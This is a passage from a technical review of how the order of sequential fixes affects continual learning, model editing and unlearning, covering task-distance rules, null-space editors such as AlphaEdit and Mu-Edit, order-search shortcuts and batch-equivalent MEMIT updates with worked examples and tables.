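Fixing easy failures first leaves the hardest ones until last, and those may do the most harm. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice ten times a day, and the developer spends a month on easier fixes first. The delay allows about 300 more dangerous answers. In the tests on edits, easy-first order changed the score by about a point compared with the default order, and not always for the better, which is a poor reason to delay fixing a harmful failure.

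The case against fixing hard failures first is also weaker when only a few are urgent. In the experiment, hundreds of the hardest edits came first. Making five hard edits and then returning to an ordinary mixture is much closer to the default order, which did about as well as easy-first. If there are hundreds of urgent hard edits, norm anchoring would probably help more than reordering them.

Later fixes could still damage an urgent fix made early, so the developer would have to keep retesting it. Another option is to fix the urgent failure immediately in the deployed model, but keep the original weights and a list of every fix. Once enough fixes have accumulated, the developer can start again from the original weights and apply all the fixes together or in a better order, so the urgent one doesn't have to come first in the final model.

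Sometimes one fix should come before another regardless of difficulty, as with Markowitz and colleagues' edits about the British prime minister and the prime minister's spouse. A developer who sorted those two edits by difficulty could easily put them in the wrong order.

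## Should similar fixes be placed together or apart?

Sorting fixes by difficulty ignores how they relate to one another, but interference depends on those relationships. A developer with ten fixes about medicine and ten about law could finish one subject before starting the other, or alternate between them. Most continual learning research supports alternating, while some newer work on model editing seems to support finishing one subject first.

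### Dissimilar neighbours

In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) expected a network to forget least when each task resembled the one before it. They first tested a small network that classified striped patterns, and found that swapping the second and third of three tasks changed average forgetting by 11 percentage points. In sequences of six tasks, changing the order affected forgetting significantly more than changing the random seed.

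To plan an order, they needed a distance between tasks. They trained a copy of the model on task j alone and calculated

c(j, k) = g_kᵀ H_j g_k,

where H_j is the Hessian of task j's loss at those weights and g_k is the gradient of task k's loss at the same weights. Task j's own gradient is close to zero there, so a small step on task k with learning rate η raises task j's loss by about ½η²c(j, k). The distance therefore estimates how much damage the first step on the new task does to the old one.

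For each set of tasks, they compared the order with the smallest total distance between neighbouring tasks, the order with the largest, and a random order. The table shows how much less the network forgot when it learned the tasks in the largest-distance order.

| Tasks | Compared with smallest distance | Compared with random order |
|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns | 6.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 9.8 points | 5.3 points |
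| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |

The result was the opposite of what they had expected. All four gaps in the middle column were statistically significant, but only the MNIST gap was significant in the last column. Planning the order this way therefore clearly beat the worst plan, but didn't reliably beat shuffling. The effect may also shrink as the sequence gets longer, since the CIFAR-10 sequences had five tasks and the CIFAR-100 sequences had ten.

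By this measure, related tasks can be farther apart than unrelated ones. In the two-weight model, fix A leaves the weights at (1, 0), where fix B's gradient is (−3, −3), so the distance from A to B is 9. If B instead requires an output of 4 for the input (0, 1), which is unrelated to A, the distance is 0. However, Bell and Lawrence also tested the striped patterns using a more ordinary distance, based on the true differences between tasks, and the largest-distance order again beat the smallest, by 5.6 points.

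### Why a bigger step can leave less damage

It seems odd that a model should forget less when each new task does more damage to the last one. The linear theory offers an explanation. Each fit is a perpendicular projection, so for compatible tasks Pythagoras' theorem gives

(new distance to joint solution)² = (old distance)² − (length of the step)².

A model usually has to take a longer step when the new task is unlike the one it has just learned, and longer steps bring it closer to a solution that satisfies every task.

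For example, suppose a model has two weights and four tasks, and any weights on a task's line solve that task. The lines cross at the joint solution, at angles of 0°, 20°, 40° and 60°. The model starts on the first task's line, at a distance of 1 from the joint solution, and every input has length 1.

| Order of tasks | Squared error on first task, just after second | Final distance to joint solution | Final average squared error on earlier tasks |
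|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 20°, 60°, 0°, 40° | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The order with dissimilar neighbours does more than twice as much damage at first, but its final error is about 16 times smaller.

Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, tested a rule that always picks the remaining task that would move the weights furthest. The rule beat random order on artificial regression problems and on 50 image-classification tasks, where they trained only a final linear layer on top of a pretrained network. But they also constructed sets of tasks on which the rule leaves an average loss of about an eighth, on a scale where the loss can't exceed 1, however many tasks there are, while the expected loss under random order shrinks towards zero. Switching to random order once the steps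 become small avoids this failure.

Tsipory and colleagues also point out that placing similar tasks next to each other can be better during learning, because a model does better on a new task right after learning a similar one. A developer who releases the model after every fix might care about that, but one who releases it only after the last fix should care more about the final average.

### Less forgetting without a better model

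Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived an exact formula for expected forgetting in linear models with random inputs. They assumed that the model has more weights, p, than each task has examples, n. If the ideal weights for all T tasks have the same length, the only part of forgetting that depends on order is

1/(T − 1) × the sum of c_ij × d_ij over all pairs,

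where d_ij is the squared distance between the ideal weights for the tasks in positions i and j, with i before j. The coefficient is

c_ij = (1 − r)(r^(T−i) − r^(j−i) + r^(T−j)), with r = 1 − n/p.

Suppose two tasks are of type A and two are of type B, the types are a squared distance of 1 apart, and r is ½. The sum is 1.06 for the order ABAB, 1.13 for ABBA and 1.31 for AABB, so alternating is best. Lin and colleagues proved that alternating minimises forgetting for two equal groups with four or six tasks in total. A single outlier among otherwise identical tasks belongs in the first half of the sequence, but not first.

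Forgetting is the final error on a task minus the error just after the model learned it, so a model can score well by learning a task badly in the first place. In the example, Lin and colleagues' other formula, for the final error averaged over all tasks, gives the same value for all three orders. Compared with AABB, the alternating order makes the model learn the earlier tasks less well to begin with and shifts some of the final error onto the last task, which the forgetting score leaves out. A developer who cares about how well every fix works at the end would gain nothing from alternating here.

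Small neural networks trained on handwritten digits followed the same pattern. With two tasks of each type, an alternating order always led to the least forgetting of the six possible orders. When one of six tasks was an outlier, the best position for it was always in the first half. Each result was an average over only three seeds.

### Save the most typical task for last

In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) studied the final error directly with a *teacher-student model*. The teacher is a set of equations that generates the tasks, and the student is a linear network that learns them one at a time. Each example starts as a short list of hidden factors, s. For task i, the teacher turns these into an input A_i s and a correct output B_i s, where A_i and B_i are random matrices. Two tasks are similar if their matrices are correlated.

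When the inputs are much longer than the list of hidden factors, the average final error is

‖C_out^½ (I − (I + U)⁻¹ C_in)‖²,

where C_in and C_out hold the correlations between tasks' inputs and outputs, and I is the identity matrix. U is a copy of C_in that keeps only the entries above the diagonal. With the tasks numbered in the order of training, those entries are the ones whose row is an earlier task and whose column is a later one. Without U, renumbering the tasks would leave the error unchanged, so the whole effect of order comes from this upper triangle.

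The reason is easier to see when every task has the same output matrix. If C_ij is the input similarity of tasks i and j, the model makes a correction of size

v_j = 1 − (the sum of v_i × C_ij over all earlier tasks i)

when it learns task j. This is the part of task j that earlier tasks haven't already taught it. Each correction then spills over onto similar tasks. Spillover onto tasks still to come does no lasting harm, because the model will correct for it when it reaches them. Only spillover onto earlier tasks remains, so the final error on task i is the square of the sum of v_j × C_ij over all later tasks j.

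Suppose three tasks form a chain in which task B has a similarity of 0.5 to both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.25 to each other.

| Order | Corrections | Total final error |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.203 |
| B, A, C | 1, 0.5, 0.375 | 0.200 |
| A, C, B | 1, 0.75, 0.125 | 0.066 |

Learning B last cuts the error by two thirds. By then the model has learned from A and C most of what B requires, so learning B takes only a small correction and does little damage.

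Li and Hiratani derived two general rules by assuming that all tasks are equally similar and then varying the similarities slightly. The *periphery-to-core* rule is to begin with the least typical task and end with the most typical. The *max-path* rule is to make consecutive tasks as dissimilar as possible. The order A, C, B follows both rules. In a chain of five tasks, the worst order had about seven times the error of the best. The periphery-to-core rule works best when the tasks are fairly similar on average, and it had no clear advantage in simulations where average similarity was low. Final error is also lower under Lin and colleagues' formula when the least typical tasks are learned first.

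To try the rules on real images, Li and Hiratani estimated the similarity of each pair of tasks by training a network on one and testing it on the other. They used small networks and three image collections, mostly with five tasks per sequence. On all three collections, both rules did better than their opposites and the average random order. Periphery-to-core did slightly better than max-path on average, and its advantage over the reverse order grew as the number of tasks rose from three to seven.

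A developer could use the same method on groups of fixes by applying each group to a separate copy of the model and testing that copy on the other groups. But some good orders look bad at first. In one simulation, an order that finished well ahead of the average was behind it until about the fourth task, so a developer who judged it partway through might have abandoned it.

### When training is brief

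The theories above mostly assume that the model trains on each task until it has fully learned it. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, studied models that see each example only once. For losses with enough curvature in every direction, their upper bound on forgetting depends on

q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ,

where γ is the learning rate, μ is the minimum curvature and n is the number of examples per task. When q is below 1, which requires enough training on each task, the bound favours keeping similar tasks apart. When q is above 1, the part of the bound that depends on differences between tasks favours putting them together.

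In one study, similar tasks did better when they were close together in the training order. The study trained small networks on six tasks, two of which were identical except for their images, and moved the second of that pair further from the first.

| Position of the second similar task | Accuracy on scrambled digits | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the first | 75.4% | 23.6% |
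| Three places later | 74.2% | 23.2% |
| Five places later | 73.6% | 21.7% |

The differences were small, and there was little forgetting to prevent. On the scrambled digits, later training improved the earlier tasks on average. An upper bound on forgetting also can't be used to show that one order is better than another, because the true forgetting may be well below the bound in both orders. Still, the experiment is a reason not to apply the max-path rule to very short rounds of training. Developers usually train a fix until it works, which is closer to the setting where separating similar tasks helped.

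### Editing inside a null space

AlphaEdit, one of the editors in the experiment on difficulty, works differently from ordinary training because it restricts which changes an edit can make. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, start with the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, which form the columns of a matrix K₀. They calculate K₀K₀ᵀ and find its eigenvectors, which are directions in the space of keys. Each has an eigenvalue that reflects how much the 100,000 keys use that direction. AlphaEdit keeps only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01, puts them in the columns of a matrix Û, and forms the projection

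P = ÛÛᵀ.

If an ordinary edit would add Δ to the weight matrix W, AlphaEdit adds ΔP. Because PK₀ is almost zero,

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀,

so the layer's outputs for the protected facts hardly change.

AlphaEdit penalizes changes to the outputs of earlier edits but doesn't forbid them, so the order of edits can still matter. After 2,000 edits in sequence, a Llama-3 model edited with AlphaEdit scored 94.5% on the edited facts from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, compared with 34.6% when edited with MEMIT.

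### Ordering edits by conflict

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, found that AlphaEdit did much worse when the edits came from several domains. Each domain has its own knowledge to protect, and directions that are free in one may be in use in another. Their *Conflict Index* measures how much freedom is lost by protecting two domains at once. If K_i and K_j hold the keys to protect in each domain, the index for one layer is

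1 − (free directions shared by both) / (free directions in the domain that has fewer).

The number of free directions is the dimension of the null space. If one domain leaves 40 directions free in a layer, the other leaves 50, and they share 30, the index for that layer is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. The full index is the average over the edited layers.

The Mu-Edit method chooses the order with the lowest total conflict between neighbouring domains. Each edit protects the two domains just before it. If two domains conflict too much, Mu-Edit also drops the less important directions from one domain's protected keys, which leaves some room for new edits. The table shows final scores on Llama-3 after 500 edits in each of five domains.

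| Domain | AlphaEdit, default order | AlphaEdit, best order | Mu-Edit, default order | Mu-Edit, best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts (ZsRE) | 0.3009 | 0.5506 | 0.8197 | 0.8845 |
| Chinese-language knowledge | 0.2873 | 0.6624 | 0.7925 | 0.8505 |
| Unsafe answers | 0.2778 | 0.3396 | 0.3648 | 0.4043 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.6984 | 0.7016 | 0.7252 | 0.7479 |
| Sentiment | 0.8620 | 0.8803 | 0.8694 | 0.8838 |

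The edits in the third row taught the model to give unsafe answers, so a higher score there means the edits lasted, not that the model was safer.

Changing the order raised AlphaEdit's score on general facts by 25 points, one of the largest order effects in model editing. But this result compares only two orders, and the default may have been unusually bad. Mu-Edit gained only 6 points on the same facts, so its other features seem to make order less important.

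A test with seven domains better shows how Mu-Edit's planned order compares with random orders. Liang and colleagues ran Mu-Edit in 50 random orders and reported an interval for each domain. For general facts, the interval was 78.7% to 88.2%, and the best order scored 88.3%. Across all seven domains, the best order scored about 2 to 5 points above the middle of the interval. They describe these as confidence intervals for the average random order, but in three domains the upper end equals the best order's score, so the intervals may instead show the range of individual orders. Either way, planning helped much less than the AlphaEdit comparison suggests. They didn't run AlphaEdit in random orders.

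Liang and colleagues also propose a "greedy order" for domains that arrive one at a time, but it doesn't change when the edits happen. Mu-Edit inserts each new domain into a list of those already edited, at the position where it conflicts least with its neighbours. It then applies the new edits to the current model without repeating any earlier ones. The position only determines which domains the new edits protect, which are the two just before it in the list. If the new domain goes to the top, Mu-Edit protects none of the previously edited domains.

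In the seven-domain test, this rule scored within 1.4 points of the best order in every domain, but its scores always fell within the interval for random orders. Its success is evidence about how to choose what to protect, but it provides little evidence about the order in which to make edits.

### Putting similar edits in one batch

A developer can also make similar edits at the same time, instead of choosing how far apart to place them. Wang and Li built this into their final editor, LEMoE, after their shuffling test. LEMoE uses K-means, a standard method for grouping items, to put edits with similar meanings in the same batch.

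LEMoE gives each batch of edits a new expert network and freezes the earlier ones, so later edits can't overwrite what earlier experts have stored. A question can still go to the wrong expert, but this is less likely if each expert covers a distinct subject. With 1,000 edits in five batches, grouping similar edits in the same batch raised the share of successful edits from 78% to 82%, and success on reworded questions from 55% to 59%. Answers to unrelated questions were unaffected. The gain is modest and comes from a single comparison. The method groups edits into batches but doesn't plan the order of the batches.

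Grouping similar edits may not help with every editing method, since MEMIT performs poorly on several facts about the same subject even when they are edited in one batch. A developer should group similar edits only if the method can store them together.

### Do the two rules disagree?

Mu-Edit's rule can conflict with the advice to separate similar tasks, because its Conflict Index can be lower for similar domains than for unrelated ones. Suppose a layer has three inputs, and each domain has one key to protect. If both keys are (1, 0, 0), the domains leave the same two directions free, so the index is 0. If the keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each domain still leaves two directions free, but they share only one, so the index is 0.5. Yet in the simplest version of ROME, edits with these two different keys wouldn't interfere, while edits with identical keys would interfere as much as possible.

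A low index therefore means that two domains use similar directions, or that one uses a subset of the other's. The index doesn't depend on the content of the edits, because Liang and colleagues calculated it from separate reference texts, using the same collection of Wikipedia articles for general facts and for reading comprehension. For the same list of fixes, Mu-Edit's best order tends to put domains with similar inputs side by side, whereas Li and Hiratani's max-path rule would keep them apart.

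But they solve different problems. In ordinary training, nothing protects the earlier tasks, and a long step towards the joint solution can be worth the immediate damage to them. Mu-Edit prevents most of that damage, at least in the two domains it protects, so the main risk is that too few directions remain for a new edit. Protecting two similar domains uses fewer directions than protecting two different ones, which leaves more for the edit.

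This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested both rules on the same fixes. A researcher could order one set of edits by each rule and apply both orderings with and without the null-space restriction. If the explanation is right, dissimilar neighbours should give the better final model without the restriction, and low-conflict neighbours should with it. Until someone runs that test, a developer who fine-tunes a model on one group of fixes after another has more reason to alternate between subjects and leave the most typical group until last. A developer who uses a null-space editor has some reason to keep similar domains together, though this would probably gain only a few points over a random order.

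## Can the best order be computed?

Rules such as alternating between subjects narrow the choice of order, but they don't identify the best one. A list of k fixes has k! possible orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), and to test one, the developer has to apply the whole sequence and score the final model. Eight fixes have 40,320 orders, and fifteen have about 1.3 trillion. At an hour per fix, trying every order of eight would take about 37 years. Reusing saved intermediate models for orders that begin with the same fixes would cut this to about 12 years. Mu-Edit avoids these trials by scoring pairs of domains for conflict without making any edits, but a low score doesn't guarantee the best final model.

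Wang and colleagues looked for conditions that allow a reliable shortcut to the best order. They took a fixed list of deletion requests and scored each order by the squared distance between the final model and one retrained without the deleted data, with lower scores being better. They found two ways the problem can become simpler.

### A separate cost for each position

The score may be a sum of separate costs, one per fix, with each cost depending only on the fix and its position:

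score = c + C(π₁, 1) + C(π₂, 2) + … + C(πₖ, k)

Here πₚ is the fix in position p, C(i, p) is the cost of putting fix i in position p, and c is a constant. Wang and colleagues call this property *position additivity*. The table gives made-up costs for three fixes.

| Fix | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The best order is C, B, A, with a total of 11, even though A has the lowest number for first place. To find it, we choose one number from each row and each column so that the total is as small as possible. This is an *assignment problem*, which standard methods solve in roughly k³ arithmetic steps.

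Sorting the fixes is sometimes enough to find the best order. Suppose C(i, p) = aᵢ + sᵢhₚ, where sᵢ is how sensitive fix i is to its position and hₚ is a factor that rises or falls steadily along the sequence. If the factors are 1, 2 and 4 and the sensitivities are 3, 2 and 1, the sᵢhₚ terms add up to 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 when the most sensitive fix goes first and 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 in the reverse order.

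### When only the last few fixes matter

The score may instead depend only on the last L fixes and their order, which Wang and colleagues call *suffix localisation*. If L is 2, the orders A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D have the same score because both end with C, then D. Eight fixes have only 56 possible endings of that length. Wang and colleagues measure how closely a real case fits by taking the largest difference in score between any two orders with the same ending.

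The fixes in the ending can still interact. In one of the paper's examples, four fixes have the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the score is

2b² + ab + a²/4,

where a is the value of the third fix and b the value of the last. Suppose 2 is in second place and −1 in third. If the last fix is 1, swapping those two raises the score from 1.25 to 5. If the last fix is −2, the same swap lowers the score from 10.25 to 5. With separate position costs, the swap would have the same effect in both cases.

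### Which updates lead to which shortcut

A model with one weight shows where both patterns come from. Suppose each fix multiplies the weight w by ρ and then adds its own number b. After k fixes, the weight is

ρᵏw₀ + ρᵏ⁻¹b(π₁) + … + ρb(πₖ₋₁) + b(πₖ),

where w₀ is the starting weight. If ρ is ½, the last fix counts in full, the one before it counts half, and so on. Each contribution depends only on the fix and its position, but the score is a squared distance, and squaring the sum creates a product for every pair of fixes. In a model with many weights, the product for fixes i and j contains the dot product bᵢ · bⱼ, which is zero when the two fixes push the weights in orthogonal directions.

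Position additivity can therefore hold exactly for orthogonal fixes. Wang and colleagues prove this for when the developer takes one gradient step on the remaining data after each deletion. Position additivity is also a good approximation when the steps are small and the target is some distance away, because the products are then proportional to the square of the step size.

Suffix localisation comes from *contraction*, which means that an update brings any two models closer together. If each fix shrinks the difference between two models by a factor of ρ, then L shared fixes shrink it by a factor of ρᴸ. For example, if ρ is ½, two models that differ by 8 before the last two fixes differ by 2 afterwards. One rule with this property is a *damped Newton step*, which moves the weights a set fraction of the way to the best fit on the remaining data. In a linear model, plain gradient ascent instead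 widens the gap between two models.

Contraction alone doesn't guarantee that only the last two fixes matter. Suppose ρ is 0.8, the target is 1, and only fix A adds anything, with b = 1. The score is 0.24 if A comes first, 0.13 if it comes second, 0.04 if third and 0 if fourth. If A isn't one of the last two fixes, knowing those two doesn't determine whether the score is 0.24 or 0.13.

A developer can also combine the two shortcuts by solving a separate assignment problem for each possible ending. This ignores only the products between pairs of earlier fixes, which have both shrunk by at least ρᴸ. The error in the score is therefore at most

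B²ρ²ᴸ / (1 − ρ)²,

where B is the length of the largest bᵢ. With two fixes in the ending and ρ at ½, the shrinking factor is 1/16, compared with 1/4 for a method that ignores the earlier fixes completely.

### Why the exact answer can still be hard

These shortcuts find good orders, but finding the best one can still be hard. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether any order reaches a given score is *NP-complete*, even if every deletion is a single gradient step that brings models closer together. A fast method that always worked would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

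The proof starts from Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For each number, the proof creates two deletions that move the weights in opposite directions. The best orders keep each pair of deletions together, and whichever deletion comes first determines whether the number counts as positive or negative. An order reaches the target score only if these signed numbers add up to zero, as in 1 + 2 − 3. A fast method that always finds the best order could therefore also be used to solve Partition quickly.

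This result has little bearing on a typical list of fixes. It concerns the worst case, and Partition is hard only when the numbers are very large. In the construction, ρ also gets closer to 1 as the list grows, so the early deletions hardly fade. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the problem is still hard when ρ is a constant below 1. Most developers would also accept an order nearly as good as the best.

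### Eight trial runs out of 40,320

Wang and colleagues first tested the shortcuts on a simple image classifier. They froze a pretrained network and trained only a final linear layer by *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights. They used three cases with eight removals each and scored all 40,320 possible orders in each case, so they knew which order was best.

They then fitted the sorting formula to eight orders chosen without looking at the scores. It identified the best of the 40,320 orders in all three cases. The full table of position costs also found the best orders and fitted the scores more closely, but it needed 50 runs.

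With fifteen removals, they fitted the table to 197 runs and tested the order it predicted would be best. In all three cases, that order beat all 197 runs and another 500 sampled orders. Its score was 2.5% to 3.3% better than the sampled average.

The benefit was small, though. With eight removals, the best order was less than 1% better than the average one.

Order mattered more when the team updated every weight in an image classifier. They used two unlearning methods. NegGrad+ combines ordinary training on the remaining data with a little gradient ascent on the forget set. SalUn trains on random labels for the forget set and changes only the half of the weights with the largest gradients. The table shows how often each shortcut was accurate enough to guarantee a better order than the random average.

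| Method | Removals | Best order's typical lead over average | Position costs accurate enough | Last two removals accurate enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8 | 0.8% | 3 of 3 cases | 0 of 3 |
| NegGrad+ | 4 | 9.3% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| SalUn | 4 | 8.5% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The team also tested how quickly the effect of earlier order faded. They made the same two removals in opposite orders on two models, then applied the same two further removals to both. After that, only 6.9% of the median difference in score remained with NegGrad+, and 10.2% with SalUn. Each figure comes from three cases. Both methods also train on the remaining data, which probably makes the two models behave more alike.

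More training per removal didn't always erase more of the history. With NegGrad+, 32% of the difference remained after 3 steps per removal, 7% after 12, 12% after 24 and 28% after 48.

Predicting the best order was also harder in full networks. With eight removals, the team fitted both shortcuts to 112 runs in each of three cases, then tried the six orders that the shortcuts recommended. The six ranked 1st, 2nd, 13th, 19th, 20th and 46th against 448 orders the team had already run. For four of the six, picking 113 of those 448 orders at random would have had at least a 97% chance of finding one as good. The shortcuts described the scores well, but they didn't reliably reduce the number of runs needed to find a good order.

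A bigger practical problem is that the score requires a retrained model for comparison, and a developer who has that model could use it instead. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their procedure uses fewer resources than retraining. In three reruns, the shortcuts also worked with two scores that don't need a retrained model, but the team ran this check after the main experiments.

The shortcuts may also be most accurate when order matters least. In a test with damped Newton steps, the team varied how much of the difference between two models each removal preserved. When each removal preserved 90%, the best order's lead over the average was 5.0% of the score before any removals. When each preserved 25%, the score could be predicted much more accurately from the last two removals, but the lead fell to 0.7%.

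All these experiments deleted data from image or text classifiers, so they don't show that fixes to a large language model would follow either pattern. The runaway growth of weights under MEMIT, for example, looks more like the opposite of contraction.

### How good is a random order?

A developer who can't predict the best order can try several random ones and keep the best. With 20 random orders, there is an 88% chance that at least one is in the best tenth of all possible orders, however many fixes are on the list. If most orders give similar results, as in the ridge experiments, even one random order is nearly as good as the best.

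Guarantees also exist for a single random order in linear models, if one set of weights satisfies every task and the model learns each task fully. The bounds below limit the average squared error, which is scaled so that it can't exceed 1.

If the model learns T tasks once each, the error bound that Evron and colleagues proved shrinks as 1/T^¼. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved this to 1/√T. The full bound is 13/√T, which is below 1 only when there are more than 169 tasks, so it guarantees nothing about a list of eight fixes. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take 16,900 tasks.

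The guarantees are much stronger when the developer draws tasks at random and can repeat them. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, studied the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure for solving equations one at a time. At each step, the method makes the smallest change that satisfies the current equation, as the fixes in the two-weight model do. If every input has the same length, the expected error after k fits is at most 3/k, so 30 fits guarantee an expected error of at most 0.1. A bound from Schliserman and Koren covers tasks with any number of examples and equals 20/k on the same scale.

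The proof of the 3/k bound relies on the order being random. When every input has length 1, the squared error on the next task equals the reduction in squared distance to the joint solution from fitting that task. Because the draws are independent, a sequence of k + 1 fits with any one left out has the same distribution as a sequence of k fits. The expected reduction from one more fit therefore equals the average effect of leaving out one of the k + 1 fits. Those effects add up to at most three times the starting squared distance, so their average is at most 3/(k + 1) times the starting squared distance.

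AI models found this proof. Gemini suggested a link to another branch of mathematics but cited a theorem that doesn't exist, and ChatGPT then produced a complete argument. Dereziński and Dong's previous paper, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026), had proved a convergence rate of only 1/k^¾.

### When a greedy order fails

A *greedy* order is another way to avoid a search. One greedy rule, from Tsipory and colleagues, picks whichever remaining task would move the weights furthest. A version that needs less computation picks the task with the largest current error. It did about as well in their experiments, even when they estimated the errors from 1% of the data. For eight fixes, this version takes at most 36 quick measurements and one full sequence of training.

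When each task appears only once, both versions fail on the constructed tasks described earlier, leaving an average error of about an eighth. Allowing the rule to choose a task again prevents this failure, and the error after k fits then falls at least as fast as 1/k^⅓. The proven rate for random draws is faster, but both rates describe the worst case. On randomly generated tasks, the greedy order with repeats reduced the error more quickly than random draws did.

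A greedy order, which takes the longest step each time, has a useful guarantee for a short list in one special case, where each task leaves the weights only one direction in which to move freely. The average error after T tasks is then at most 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, which is less than 0.05 for eight tasks. Most fixes to a large model leave far more directions free, so this guarantee wouldn't apply to them.

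Some of the theory now goes beyond linear models. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) studies random and repeating orders in a class of deep networks, again assuming that one set of weights can handle every task.

### Fixes that arrive over time

Wang and colleagues assume that every request is already waiting when the developer chooses an order. In practice, failures appear over months, and a developer can reorder only the fixes they haven't yet applied. If eight failures arrive in two batches of four, and the developer fixes each batch before the next arrives, only 576 of the 40,320 orders are possible. If they arrive in pairs, only 16 are possible. Waiting for a larger batch allows more choice but leaves known failures in the deployed model for longer.

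The guarantees for random orders may not apply either, because failures rarely arrive in a random order. Users tend to find the most common failures first, and a new feature can produce a run of similar reports. Shuffling each batch only partly breaks up these patterns.

If the updates contract strongly, the order within earlier batches has little effect on the final model, so the developer loses little by being unable to change it. Otherwise, a poor order in an early batch could still affect the model after many later fixes.

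## When can one-at-a-time fixes equal a joint fix?

A developer who can't choose the order of the fixes could use a method that gives the same result in every order. This is possible in theory for one family of model editors. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive an update that stores facts one at a time but always leaves the model with the same weights as a joint fix would. They call this *batch-equivalent* editing.

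### Two running sums

The method starts from the formula that MEMIT uses to store many facts together. Edit i has a key kᵢ, a target value vᵢ and a residual rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ, which is the gap between the target and the original layer's output. The joint solution is

W = W₀ + NM⁻¹, where M = C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + … and N = r₁k₁ᵀ + r₂k₂ᵀ + …

C₀ is MEMIT's summary of the keys to preserve. The edits affect the joint solution only through M and N, which are sums, so the order of their terms doesn't matter. Reordering the edits therefore can't change the joint solution as long as the keys and targets stay fixed.

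To add one more edit, write the solution as (W − W₀)M = N. A new edit with key k and target v adds kkᵀ to M and (v − W₀k)kᵀ to N. Subtracting the old equation from the new one and rearranging gives the sequential update:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ(new M)⁻¹

Plain MEMIT, applied one edit at a time, uses C₀ + kkᵀ in place of the new M, which leaves out the earlier keys.

The two-weight model illustrates the difference. Let C₀ be the identity matrix. Fix A again requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and fix B requires an output of 4 for the input (1, 1).

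| Order | After the first fix, either method | After both, plain MEMIT | After both, batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | (0.5, 0) | (1.67, 1.17) | (1.2, 1.4) |
| B then A | (1.33, 1.33) | (1.17, 1.33) | (1.2, 1.4) |

When A is fixed second, its output has to fall from 1.33 towards 1. Plain MEMIT lowers only w₁, which also lowers the output for B's input. The batch-equivalent update lowers w₁ by 0.13 and raises w₂ by 0.07, so B's output falls less.

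The result differs from the earlier joint fix, (1, 3), because C₀ keeps the weights close to their starting values of zero. When C₀ is a hundred times smaller, the method gives (1.02, 2.95) in both orders. Batch-equivalent editing therefore removes the effect of order, but there is still a trade-off between storing new facts and preserving old ones.

### Ten thousand edits

Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits, one at a time, to Qwen3, a model with 8 billion weights. The table shows the results for the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT. They ran MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on the model edited with CounterFact.

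| Edits so far | CounterFact edits | CounterFact, reworded | ZsRE edits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 93.4% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 90.9% | 70.5% |

Fixing all 10,000 facts jointly gave exactly the same editing scores as those in the last row, so order can't explain the decline from 98.8% to 91.3%. The scores probably fell because the same weights had to store more facts.

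Liu and colleagues attribute the stability to limits on how far the weights can move. They prove upper limits on the size of the weight matrix after t edits, assuming that keys and residuals stay bounded and keys cover every direction well enough. The limit grows in proportion to t for plain MEMIT and to log t for what they call *history-regularised* editors, which add the earlier keys to their formula. It stays constant for the batch-equivalent update.

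The proof includes an example with one weight that starts at 0, where C₀ is 1 and every edit has a key of 1 and a residual of 1. After 10,000 edits, the weight is 5,000 with the plain update, about 8.8 with the history-regularised update and just under 1 with the batch-equivalent update.

The weights can keep changing even when the limit is constant. In the Qwen3 experiment, the first edited layer grew by 25% between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, though the next layer grew by only 7%. The limits also assume that the residuals stay bounded, but larger weights can lead to larger residuals, so the limits don't rule out the runaway growth that norm anchoring prevents.

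### Does AlphaEdit already do this?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, argue that AlphaEdit is stable because it already matches a joint fix, not because of its null-space projection. AlphaEdit's formula includes the keys of all earlier edits, and they prove that its updates add up to the joint solution of its own objective.

To test this, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, in batches of 100, with and without the earlier keys in the formula.

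| Editor | Edit success with earlier keys | Edit success without them |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.9% | 57.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 56.4% |

A collapsed model would score about 50% on this measure, so AlphaEdit's projection alone didn't prevent collapse. Without the earlier keys, the edited Llama-3 also could no longer predict ordinary Wikipedia text well, though Qwen2.5 got only slightly worse at it.

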